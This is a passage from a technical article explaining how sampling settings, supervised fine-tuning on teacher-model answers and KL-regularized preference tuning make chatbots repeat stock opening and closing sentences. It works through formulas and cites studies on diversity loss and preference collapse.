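so about 22% of answers would deviate from it somewhere. In practice the software often applies top-p before it draws. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, introduced this method under the name nucleus sampling. A model gives a tiny probability to each of tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens. Together they add up to enough that a long text will sooner or later include one, and the text then tends to go off course. To avoid this, Holtzman and colleagues keep only the smallest set of tokens $V^{(p)}$ for which

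$$\sum_{v \in V^{(p)}} P(v \mid \text{text so far}) \ge p$$

The software sets all other probabilities to zero and divides the remaining ones by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. With $p = 0.9$, a top token at 0.97 reaches $p$ by itself, so its probability becomes $0.97/0.97 = 1$. The same happens at all eight steps, so the opener that appeared in 78% of answers now appears in every one.

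The effect is larger when the model is less certain of the opener. If each of the eight tokens had a probability of exactly 0.9, the opener would appear in 43% of answers without top-p and in all of them with it. An opener can therefore appear in every answer without an output filter, and the model may be much less certain of it than that consistency suggests.

The first token of an opener is usually the least certain. In the earlier example, "Great" had probability 0.6, "The" 0.3 and "Sure" 0.1. If "Great" leads into an eight-token opener whose other tokens are each at 0.97, the opener appears in about 48% of answers under plain sampling. Top-p at 0.9 removes "Sure" and raises "Great" to $0.6/0.9$, or two thirds. The other seven tokens become certain, so the opener appears in 67% of answers. A similar opener starting with "Sure" would drop from 8% of answers to none. Top-p therefore makes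 the most common openers more common and can remove rarer ones, but which openers are common depends on the model's own probabilities.

A low temperature has a similar effect. At $T = 0.5$, a probability of 0.97 rises to at least 0.999, so the eight-token opener appears in more than 99% of answers even without top-p.

### Spans that return in the same order

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed picture of where repetition falls within an answer. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts from RLHF-tuned models and from base models, again with top-p at 0.9 for the tuned models, and looked for shared wording. On average, the most common ten-word sequence for a prompt appeared in about 60% of the RLHF model's answers. About a quarter of the answers shared a sequence of 25 words, roughly a full sentence.

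Li and colleagues set top-p to 0.7 for the base models, a stricter setting, so that both kinds of model would have a similar overall variety of word sequences. The base models still reused long sequences much less. The RLHF models' variety was in the text between the fixed passages.

Li and colleagues found the fixed passages by lining up the 100 answers to each prompt with software that biologists use to compare genetic sequences. They call a passage an anchor span if at least 30 characters of it occur at the same place in at least 20% of the answers. A hundred answers about the differences between Python and JavaScript shared several anchor spans, word for word and in the same order. The overlap was high throughout the RLHF models' answers and highest near the beginning and the end.

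Li and colleagues suggest that these spans work as an implicit blueprint. One odd token can lead to others and derail a long answer. If certain sentences are almost sure to come later, the model has fixed points to return to as it writes the text in between. Training on rewards might favour such passages because reusing wording that scored well before is less risky than trying something new.

They also trained a simple classifier to predict upcoming tokens from a model's internal activity, and it did better on the RLHF model's own text than on the base model's. But it predicted at most three tokens beyond the next one, and a closing sentence may be hundreds of tokens away, so this is weak evidence that the model prepares its ending in advance. An RLHF model's text is also easier to predict in general, which could explain the result even if the model doesn't plan ahead.

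The overlap at the end is still the best evidence in these studies that closings repeat more than the middle of an answer does. But those hundred answers all respond to the same prompt, so the ending they share might be a remark about choosing between two programming languages, which no answer about bread would contain. The study would have to compare endings across its 80 prompts to show that answers on different topics share a stock closing.

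### When to stop

An answer ends when the software draws a special end marker, which competes with every other token at every step. The model has no separate mechanism for detecting that an answer is complete. According to *Controlling Summarization Length Through EOS Token Weighting* (2025), the training error on this marker is the only part of ordinary training on examples that directly teaches a model how long its output should be. Post-training can also change which marker a model uses. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) compared a base model and a tuned model that both recognised the same two markers, and found that the base model put most of its stopping probability on a general end marker, while the tuned model favoured the marker that ends a turn in a conversation.

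These facts suggest how a closer could become habitual. Suppose most example answers in SFT end with an offer of more help. A model trained on them would learn to give the end marker a high probability after an offer and a low one before it. When the content ran out, the model would therefore probably keep writing. A summary or an offer would be a likely continuation because either fits after almost anything, while a new fact would have to be relevant and not already in the answer. None of these studies tested this explanation.

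Closers have another advantage, which a little arithmetic shows. An opener has one chance to appear, but a closer gets a new chance after every sentence. Imagine that after each sentence of content the model stops with probability 2%, writes an offer and then stops with probability 5%, and otherwise writes more content. The offer looks rare at any given point. But more content only postpones the choice, so the share of answers that eventually end with an offer is

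$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.02} \approx 71\%$$

Real probabilities will change as an answer fills up, but the ratio between offering and stopping matters more than the size of either.

A closer also has more text before it than an opener, since it follows most of the answer as well as the question, and it can draw on the answer's subject. We should therefore expect closers to repeat less exactly than openers, with a fixed beginning such as "If you want, I can" and an ending that depends on the topic. The offers that users complained about in March 2026 fit this pattern, but they were selected examples and may not be typical.

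The one count of such wording across many prompts is much lower than the complaints suggest. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) searched GPT-5.4's answers to 383 different questions about purchases and found soft offers to follow up in 4.3% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the list of phrases was not exhaustive. These offers may not all be the last sentence of an answer, so a direct test would look only at last sentences. With an open model, the test could also record the probability of the end marker just before the closing sentence, which would show whether the model was already likely to stop there.

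## How example answers teach stock sentences

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first stage in which a developer trains a model on complete assistant answers. If those answers open and close alike, the model can learn to repeat the same openings and closings at this stage, before anyone compares its replies.

### Matching the example token by token

The developer gives the model a question $x$ together with an example answer $y$ of $n$ tokens. The model computes next-token probabilities as usual, except that the text so far comes from the example. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) gives the standard loss, which is the quantity that training reduces:

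$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each token in an example answer adds one term to the training loss. The term is zero when the model gives that token a probability of 1, and it grows as the probability falls. All terms have equal weight, so in an answer about sourdough, "Certainly" counts as much as a token in the oven temperature, although only a wrong temperature would spoil the bread.

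Suppose 300 of 1,000 example answers start with "Certainly", and the base model gives that word a probability of 2% at the start of an answer. Inside the model each token has a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. An example that starts with "Certainly" pushes its score up in proportion to 1 − 0.02. An example that starts differently pushes the score down in proportion to 0.02. The average push is

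$$0.3 \times 0.98 - 0.7 \times 0.02 = 0.28$$

which is the word's share of the examples (0.30) minus its current probability (0.02). "Sourdough" might start one answer in the 1,000, so its average upward push can't exceed 0.001.

A simplified model shows why the habit carries over to new topics. Let the score for "Certainly" be $b + w_{\text{topic}}$, where $b$ applies to every question and $w_{\text{topic}}$ only to questions on one topic. All 1,000 examples adjust $b$, but only the tax examples adjust $w_{\text{tax}}$. When a user later asks about beekeeping, which none of the examples covered, $b$ still raises the score for "Certainly". A real network has no single parameter like $b$, but the same marker comes before every example answer, so whatever the network computes from that marker gets much the same correction each time.

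If 300 of 1,000 example answers start with "Certainly", a model that fits them well after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would start roughly 30% of its answers that way, because training stops raising the word's probability once it matches the word's share of the examples. If all 300 were replies to requests for instructions, the model might also learn to keep the word for those requests. Matching the examples doesn't by itself turn a minority habit into a universal one. If a chatbot uses one opener in 90% of its answers, either its examples did the same or something else raised the figure, such as the sampling settings or preference tuning.

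### Few authors, many questions

Developers seldom publish the guidelines they give to people who write example answers, so the effect of those guidelines mostly has to be inferred. If ten people write equal numbers of examples, and each uses a different favourite opener in half of their answers, each opener appears in 5% of the examples. A model trained on them probably won't seem repetitive. If one person writes all the examples, a single opener appears in 50% of them. A template with a fixed first line could bring the figure close to 100%. A guideline such as "acknowledge the request first" has a weaker effect on wording because the ten writers can follow it in different ways, but they will probably settle on a few common phrases.

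When a developer uses a model to write the examples, millions of them can come from what is in effect a single author. Researchers call this model the teacher and the model trained on its answers the student. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* describes a procedure in which the developer keeps the original questions, replaces the answers with the teacher's, and trains students of several sizes on the same set. If the developer added more varied questions, the same teacher would still write all the answers.

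The settings used to sample the teacher also affect the examples. In the earlier example, a temperature of 0.5 raised the share of answers starting with "Great" from 60% to 78%. A student that matches those answers will start with "Great" 78% of the time at a temperature of 1. If someone then samples the student at 0.5 to train a third model, "Great" will start 94% of the new examples. This increase can happen even if nobody prefers "Great". If both models were sampled at a temperature of 1 with no top-p, the share would stay at about 60%.

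### Copies of ChatGPT

After ChatGPT's release, several groups trained small open models on its answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested that claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They collected ChatGPT answers from dialogues that users had shared online, a published comparison of human and ChatGPT answers, and two Discord servers. They then fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of this material. The questions were varied, and even the most similar ones shared little wording, but ChatGPT had written all the answers.

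To measure the copying, the researchers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's. They also compared two ChatGPT answers to the same question, as a rough upper limit for similarity.

| Measure | Before imitation | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
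| Correlation with ChatGPT's answer length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The summary paragraph is the most like a stock closing of these features. The first 20 million tokens brought most of the gain, and the final 48% is not far below ChatGPT's agreement with itself. The figures record only whether an answer had such a paragraph, so they don't show how often the wording matched. Gudibande and colleagues print one pair of answers about a reinforcement learning method, and both final paragraphs start with "Overall, actor-critic algorithms". ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the imitation model's answer was entirely wrong. "Overall" is one of the words that Sun and colleagues later found typical of GPT-4o.

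Factual accuracy did not improve with the style. On questions about facts in Wikipedia, the 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 17% to 10% after the broad imitation training, and the 13-billion-parameter model dropped from 20% to 15%. ChatGPT scored 31%. Crowd workers still rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. The loss may partly explain the difference, because a habit of style recurs in thousands of examples, while a particular fact may appear in only one.

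The paper's broader conclusion, that imitation teaches style but not content, does not hold in general. Even in 2023, training on a narrower set of about 6,000 factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT raised accuracy from 17% to 22% in the smaller model and from 20% to 27% in the larger one. More recently, the Olmo 3 model that Karouzos and colleagues studied went from 52% to 92% on school word problems after SFT on other models' written-out reasoning. Student models can learn content from a teacher if the examples are numerous or well targeted, but they seem to learn its style from almost any examples.

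The imitation models also produced less toxic text as the amount of imitation data grew, because they learned to decline requests much as ChatGPT did. OpenAI had deliberately trained ChatGPT to do this, while other people's models learned it from examples alone.

Sun and colleagues separated the teacher's influence from that of the base model. A classifier could distinguish Llama 3.1 8B from Gemma 2 9B with 96.5% accuracy, but this fell to 59.8% after both were tuned on the same ChatGPT dialogues. Guessing would score 50%. They also tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's answers to the same questions. The classifier distinguished the two copies with 98.9% accuracy. In both experiments, the teacher strongly influenced the students' answers. But because the classifier used whole answers, its accuracy doesn't show whether Qwen learned Gemma's "let me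 know if".

According to *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), developers already commonly train on the outputs of strong competing models, and a model that can recite its training data may pass some of it on to models trained on its outputs. A sentence that a contractor wrote for one company's examples could therefore turn up in the answers of another company's chatbot, even if the second company never saw those examples.

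### Two lines of Olmo 3

If training on few authors makes a model's answers more uniform, a model with two teachers should vary less than one with many. The Think and Instruct lines of Olmo 3 offer the best available comparison. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, most with about 500 prompts. Think's two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, supplied about 2.3 million SFT examples. Instruct's 2.2 million examples came from sources that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The researchers removed Think's visible reasoning and compared only the replies a user would read.

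The table sets the average losses of diversity at SFT and DPO beside those for six of the tasks.

| Task | Think, SFT | Think, DPO | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 tasks | 62% | 4% | 38% | 23% |
| Open-ended requests (Alpaca) | 56% | 7% | 47% | 15% |
| Requests from real users (WildBench) | 52% | 2% | 61% | 2% |
| Contested questions (PRISM) | 75% | 3% | 65% | 11% |
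| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 56% | 6% | 49% | 9% |
| News summaries (XSum) | 80% | 6% | 37% | 44% |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | 60% | 8% | 9% | 63% |

On the four tasks closest to everyday chatbot use, from open-ended requests to stories, SFT accounted for most of the loss in both lines. DPO looks important in the Instruct line's averages because it caused large losses on tasks such as summarising news, reading code and solving some of the mathematics problems. Karouzos and colleagues describe Think's greater loss at SFT as uniform across the 15 tasks, but in their figures Instruct lost more on requests from real users.

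The models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model stayed close to it in both quality and diversity. A language model judge chose their stories over the base model's only about half the time, but chose the finished Think and Instruct models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. On school word problems, they got 50% to 61% right, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Some of the diversity that SFT removes consists of wrong answers, which few users would want.

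Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's steep early loss to the similarity of answers from only two teachers. This explanation fits the arithmetic about authors, but their comparison is observational. The developer built the two lines for different purposes, and they differ in more than the number of teachers. Think's examples contain long reasoning, for instance, while Instruct's include calls to outside software.

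The starting points differ too, since Instruct began from Think's SFT model. On contested questions, the average distance between answers was 0.41 in the base model, 0.10 after Think's SFT and 0.14 after Instruct's. So Instruct's broader examples restored a little variety to a model that had already lost most of it. The study didn't train the base model directly on Instruct's examples, so we can't tell how much variety broader data would have preserved. A cleaner experiment would train copies of one base model on the same questions, with answers from one, two, five or ten teachers.

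For stock sentences, the study's choice of measure is a bigger problem than its design. The study covered only repetition among answers to the same prompt, and it did not count openers. For stories, its measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model, while diversity in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The rise in varied wording has little bearing on stock phrases. If 16 answers of 300 words each share a six-word opener, the opener makes up only 2% of the text, and varied wording in the other 98% will easily outweigh it.

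Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, used a measure that should be more sensitive to openers. They drew ten answers to each prompt from the successive stages of an older model, OLMo 2, and limited each answer to 100 tokens, so an opener makes up more of the text. They then gave nine of the answers to a separate base model and calculated how unpredictable the tenth still was. If nine answers begin with "Certainly!", the same word at the start of the tenth is easy to predict. They multiplied the result by a measure of how plausible the answers were, so that gibberish would not count as diversity.

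On 150 general requests, the score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. SFT accounted for about three quarters of the decline. On a second set of 39 prompts, it accounted for a little over 60%.

Some of that drop may come from the chat template. Khoriaty and colleagues gave the base model plain prompts but put the tuned models' prompts in their chat template, and Yun and colleagues found that a template can reduce variety by itself. The score also compares only answers to the same prompt. To measure repetition across prompts with the same method, researchers could take the nine answers from nine different questions and score only the first sentence of the tenth.

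### Shared phrases and shared training data

When chatbots from two companies use the same sentence, it is tempting to conclude that one learned from the other. How far the sentence supports that conclusion depends on a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{both use the sentence} \mid \text{shared training text})}{P(\text{both use the sentence} \mid \text{no shared training text})}$$

The most familiar openers and closers are the weakest evidence of copying, because chatbots are likely to use them whether or not they shared training text. In an invented example, two chatbots would both use "I hope this helps" with probability 0.9 if they shared training text and 0.6 if they didn't, since people have long ended helpful messages that way. The ratio is 1.5, so the match barely changes the odds that they shared text. For an odd phrase that few people write, the probabilities might be 0.3 and 0.01, which gives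 a ratio of 30.

Apart from ordinary usage, two companies' chatbots may share polite phrases because their raters have similar tastes and reward the same wording. The companies' human writers may also use the same chatbot. Gudibande and colleagues noted in 2023 that language models had already become common aids for crowd workers. The researchers also found much of their ChatGPT text on public web pages, where any developer collecting web data could have picked it up. Even if a chatbot introduced itself by a competitor's name, that would show exposure to text by or about the competitor's product, but not that anyone had deliberately trained it on that product's answers.

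Sun and colleagues tried to infer such relationships from the models' answers. They trained a classifier on answers from five of six models and then gave it answers from the sixth. When Grok was left out, the classifier labelled 82.8% of its answers as ChatGPT's, and Claude and Gemini showed a similar tendency. This is suggestive, but the classifier had to pick one of the five models even if none fit. Resemblance also does not show which model influenced the other. When ChatGPT was left out, the classifier assigned most of its answers to Phi-4, a model whose developer used a lot of synthetic data. When Phi-4 was left out, most of its answers were assigned to ChatGPT or DeepSeek.

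A set of distinctive sentence patterns is better evidence of which model taught a student model than a single sentence is. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) describes an experiment with student models whose teachers were known. For each candidate teacher, the researchers selected ten sentence patterns that distinguished it from the other candidates. Students tended to reproduce their own teacher's patterns, even after the researchers removed formatting markers that the teachers left in the training data. Longer lists eventually included patterns that several models shared.

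Ten patterns are stronger evidence of a shared source than one because the likelihood ratios of independent patterns multiply. If each pattern were twice as likely with a shared source as without one, the combined ratio would be $2^{10}$, or 1,024. The true ratio would be lower because one underlying style can produce several of the patterns. An outsider studying a commercial chatbot also cannot assume that the real teacher is among the candidates, as it was in this experiment.

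A missing phrase is also weak evidence, because a developer can delete "Certainly!" from a teacher's answers before training a student on them, and the student may still learn the teacher's other habits. Searching the training examples would be more reliable, but it is possible only when the developer has published them.

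## How preference tuning turns a common phrase into a near-universal one

Supervised fine-tuning raises an opener's frequency only as far as its share of the example answers. Preference tuning can raise it further, from 5% of answers to half or nearly all of them, even if raters like the opener only slightly.

### Reward minus a penalty

If RLHF only maximised the reward model's score, the best strategy would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, illustrate this with two answers, one of which 51% of raters prefer. A model that only maximised reward would always give the preferred answer.

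Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is usually the chatbot as it was after SFT. For a question $x$, training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y p(y \mid x) \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The first sum is the average reward $r$ over the answers $y$ that the model might give. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero when the tuned model matches the reference model and grows as the two models differ more. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

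To find the best $p$, write the reward as $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$ and move it inside the second sum. The whole expression becomes

$$-\beta \sum_y p(y \mid x) \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The terms under the fraction line don't add up to 1, but dividing each by their total, $Z(x)$, turns them into a set of probabilities:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

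The objective is now $\beta \log Z(x)$, which training cannot change, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $p$ and $p^*$. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when $p$ equals $p^*$, so $p^*$ is the optimum. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

$Z(x)$ cancels when we compare two answers, $a$ and $b$, to the same question:

$$\frac{p^*(a \mid x)}{p^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)} \times e^{(r(x,a) - r(x,b))/\beta}$$

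A reward gap of $r(a) - r(b)$ multiplies the odds of $a$ over $b$ by $e^{(r(a) - r(b))/\beta}$. Developers usually fit reward models on the assumption that raters prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability $1/(1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))})$, so a gap of 0.3 corresponds to raters choosing $a$ in 57% of comparisons. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets $\beta$ to 0.1 in all experiments with its method. At that value, a gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds by $e^3$, or about 20. A gap of 1, which corresponds to a 73% preference, multiplies them by about 22,000.

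### Typicality bias

Raters may have a general preference that favours stock phrases. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people tend to prefer familiar, predictable text even when it is no better than the alternative. They call this typicality bias and relate it to findings in psychology, such as that people come to like what they have seen often. They use a base model's log-probability as a measure of how typical an answer is, and add it to the reward with a weight $\alpha$:

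$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's actual usefulness. (They also include a noise term that depends only on the question, which cancels.) Substituting this into the formula for $p^*$ gives

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

The reference probability now has an exponent above 1 whenever $\alpha$ is positive. Among equally useful answers, this works like lowering the temperature, so common answers become more common and rare ones almost disappear.

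To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and found that the answer that was more probable under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with that of GLM 4.5, with standard errors of 0.07. A second analysis, which used 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, gave estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

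These estimates are well above zero, but something other than a taste for the familiar could explain them. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer, and a base model may well assign a higher probability to the clearer one. Length could also explain the estimates. Tokens tend to become more predictable as an answer goes on, so longer answers often have a higher average log-probability. If raters preferred longer answers, the regression could show a positive $\alpha$.

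With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 6.7. A reference model might use four openers in 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of its answers to some question. If the rest of the answer is equally useful and equally varied after each opener, raising these shares to the power 6.7 and rescaling them gives 87%, 13%, 1% and almost 0%.

The estimate does not support an exponent of 6.7. *Verbalized Sampling* describes a regression on the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, summed over all its tokens. If raters respond to the average, the bonus for an answer of $n$ tokens is $(\alpha/n) \log p_{\text{ref}}$, and the exponent is $1 + \alpha/(\beta n)$. For an answer of 200 tokens, that is only 1.03.

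| Share in the reference model | Exponent 1.03 (200 tokens) | Exponent 1.57 (10 tokens) | Exponent 6.7 (1 token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 48% | 87% |
| 30% | 30% | 31% | 13% |
| 20% | 20% | 16% | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 0% |

Typicality bias could still have a strong effect on whole answers. In the matched pairs, an answer whose average log-probability was one standard deviation higher had 1.42 times the odds of getting the better rating. At $\beta = 0.1$, tuning multiplies the model's odds of giving the more typical answer over the other by the tenth power of that, about 33. But an opener supplies only a few of the tokens in the average, so a more typical opener hardly changes how typical a long answer is. Typicality bias as measured could therefore explain repeated one-word answers much better than it explains repeated first sentences.

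The formula also uses the same model for the KL penalty and the measure of typicality, although the penalty refers to the model after SFT and typicality is measured with a base model. If SFT has taught the chatbot to start with "Certainly!" much more often than people do on the web, typicality bias, as measured with the base model, may not favour that opener.

### From one question to all of them

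Even an exponent of 6.7 would not by itself produce the same opener for every question, because it applies to each question separately. Suppose the reference model starts 40% of its answers about tax with "Certainly" and 30% with "Sure", and does the reverse for answers about bread, with two rarer openers at 20% and 10% in both cases. After sharpening, 87% of the tax answers start with "Certainly" and 87% of the bread answers start with "Sure". Answers to the same question now repeat one opener heavily, but the two openers are equally common across the two topics. One opener comes to dominate across questions only if it was already the most likely opener for most of them, or if it receives a bonus that doesn't depend on the question.

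Such a bonus is easy to add to the formula. Let the reward be the value of the content plus a constant $c$ whenever the answer starts with a particular opener. If the content is equally good and equally varied with and without the opener, then an opener with share $q$ in the reference model ends up with

$$\frac{q\, e^{c/\beta}}{q\, e^{c/\beta} + 1 - q}$$

With $q = 5\%$, $c = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this is $1.004/(1.004 + 0.95)$, or 51%. The same calculation applies to tax, bread and every other topic, so the opener now appears in about half of all answers.

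The table shows the result for other starting shares and other values of $\beta$, with the bonus always at 0.3.

| Share before tuning | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 17% | 80% |
| 5% | 7% | 9% | 51% | 96% |
| 20% | 25% | 31% | 83% | 99% |

A bonus of 0.3 means that raters choose the version with the opener 57 times in 100, a preference too mild to notice when reading the comparisons. The bonus has little effect when the penalty is strong, but when the penalty is weak it can make a fairly common opener near-universal, and top-p may then remove the remaining exceptions.

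For an opener to become near-universal, its bonus must be positive for all questions. If raters liked the opener after half of the questions and disliked it equally after the other half, its 5% share would become 51% in the first group and 0.3% in the second. An opener that the reference model uses in only one answer in 10,000 would still reach only 0.2% after a bonus of 0.3 at $\beta = 0.1$. Preference tuning therefore makes a sentence near-universal mostly when the base model or the example answers have already made it fairly common.

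### When the reference model outweighs the raters

Xiao, Li and colleagues regard this dependence on the starting point as a flaw. They argue that if 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, a model should recommend apples 70% of the time. The standard method does this only if $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model recommends both equally often. If the reference model instead recommends oranges 99% of the time, then at $\beta = 1$ the tuned model still recommends them with odds of $99 \times 30/70$, or about 98% of the time. If the reference model gives one option a probability of 0 or 1, the raters have no influence. Xiao, Li and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse, and it can occur even if the reward model captures human preferences perfectly.

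They drew two answers to each prompt from Llama 2 7B and from a smaller model, OPT-1.3B, and compared the answers' probabilities to see how lopsided real reference models are. For most prompts, one answer was far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length may explain part of this. Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so two answers of different lengths can differ in probability by many orders of magnitude.

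The same arithmetic applies to a stock opener inherited from SFT. If a model starts 99% of its answers with "Certainly!" and raters prefer answers without it 57% of the time, the opener still appears in 83% of answers after ideal preference tuning at $\beta = 0.1$, and in almost 99% at $\beta = 1$. A near-universal opener is therefore weak evidence that raters liked it, since they may have disliked it too slightly to offset how common it was before tuning.

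Xiao, Li and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety directly. At first, this made OPT-1.3B produce gibberish. They then kept the KL penalty for answers to which the reference model gave very low probability and used the new term for the rest. This brought the models' choices closer to the reward model's preferences, by 29% for Llama 2 7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B on their measure. The failed first attempt shows that the reference model keeps the output readable, which is why developers use one even though it distorts the result.

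### Is collapse built into the objective?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) go further in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They treat training as an attempt to match the optimum, $p^*$, and point out that $p^*$ is often very narrow. When it is, successful training produces collapse, whichever algorithm the developer uses.

They give two reasons, both of which follow from the ratio of two answers' probabilities. First, small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. At $\beta = 0.001$, their example of a weak penalty, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by 22,000. Second, when two answers have equal rewards, such as two correct solutions to a mathematics problem, the ratio stays what it was in the reference model, so an unusual correct solution stays unusual at every value of $\beta$.

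The title overstates the mathematical result, however. Among answers that share the top reward, the target distribution is no narrower than the reference model's. If four openers appeared in 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of answers and made no difference to the reward, those shares would stay the same. The objective leads to a single opener only if the rewards differ and the penalty is weak enough to magnify the difference, or if the reference model already used one opener almost every time.

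With the KL penalty, $p^*$ never gives zero probability to anything that the reference model can produce, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as a guarantee against collapse. In practice, the remaining probability can be too small for users to notice. In the example with the exponent of 6.7, the rarest opener keeps a probability of 0.008%, so a user would read about 12,500 answers for each one that started with it.

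### Raters or algorithm

Zhang and colleagues argue that typicality bias is a more fundamental cause than the training algorithm, because it would narrow the answers even with a perfect reward model and optimiser. Xiao, Li and colleagues make nearly the opposite claim, that the KL penalty would distort the result even with perfect data. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes the narrowing to maximising average reward itself, with the KL penalty as a counterweight that developers must tune carefully.

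All three can be right, because the effect depends on the reward gap divided by $\beta$. Raters determine the gap and the developer chooses $\beta$. Doubling $\alpha$ or halving $\beta$ raises the exponent from 6.7 to 12.4. An outsider who sees only the finished model cannot tell a strong preference under a strong penalty from a weak preference under a weak one.

Measurements from different training stages limit what any of these accounts can explain. In Olmo 3, most of the loss of diversity came during SFT, before any rater or reward model had compared two answers. The same DPO method then removed much less diversity from the Think line than from Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this partly to Think having little diversity left to lose. On three mathematics and coding tasks, DPO slightly increased Think's diversity. A formula with an exponent above 1 would not predict that increase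 for equally good answers.

### Where training misses the optimum

The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion on a model flexible enough to represent any set of probabilities. Real training can stop short of that point or go past it.

Developers often stop tuning early, which leaves the model somewhere between the reference model and $p^*$, with openers less concentrated than the formula predicts. Xiao, Li and colleagues accept that stopping early reduces the distortion, but note that it doesn't change the target.

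A network that cannot represent $p^*$ may end up narrower than $p^*$. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards of 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. The ideal result would keep all valid answers in the proportions the reference model gave them. If the network cannot do this and $\beta$ is small, it may get nearest to full reward by repeating a few answers that are almost certainly valid. The paper offers this as a qualitative prediction.

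Lanchantin and colleagues repeatedly asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed format. Even before tuning, the model named more than 10% of its people Astrid. Every answer in the right format earned a reward of 1, whatever the name. In theory, preference tuning on this reward should have left the proportions of the names unchanged, but DPO reduced the variety. The loss was more severe when the training pairs came from the model's current answers than when they came from a fixed set. Lanchantin and colleagues explain that when a model trains on its own current answers, any loss of variety also narrows the data for the next step.

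Some developers leave out the KL penalty. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning on checkable tasks had none, so the formula gives no limit on how far the answers could narrow. This stage had a small effect on average, but in the Instruct line it removed 37% of the base model's diversity on school word problems, the largest loss at any single stage outside SFT.

### Asking for several answers at once

If a model gives the same answer each time it gets a request, wording the request differently might bring back some of the variety. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method that asks for five answers together with their probabilities. The most likely reply to "tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke, but a reply to a request for five jokes and their probabilities must contain five, and Zhang and colleagues argue that the most likely such reply can approximate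 the range of jokes the base model learned.

They tested this on models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with 30 answers to each of 100 prompts per task. The scores below, averaged over the models, measure how much answers to the same prompt differ in meaning, from 0 (identical) to 100 (the maximum).

| Task | One answer per request | Five answers per request | Five answers with probabilities |
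|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

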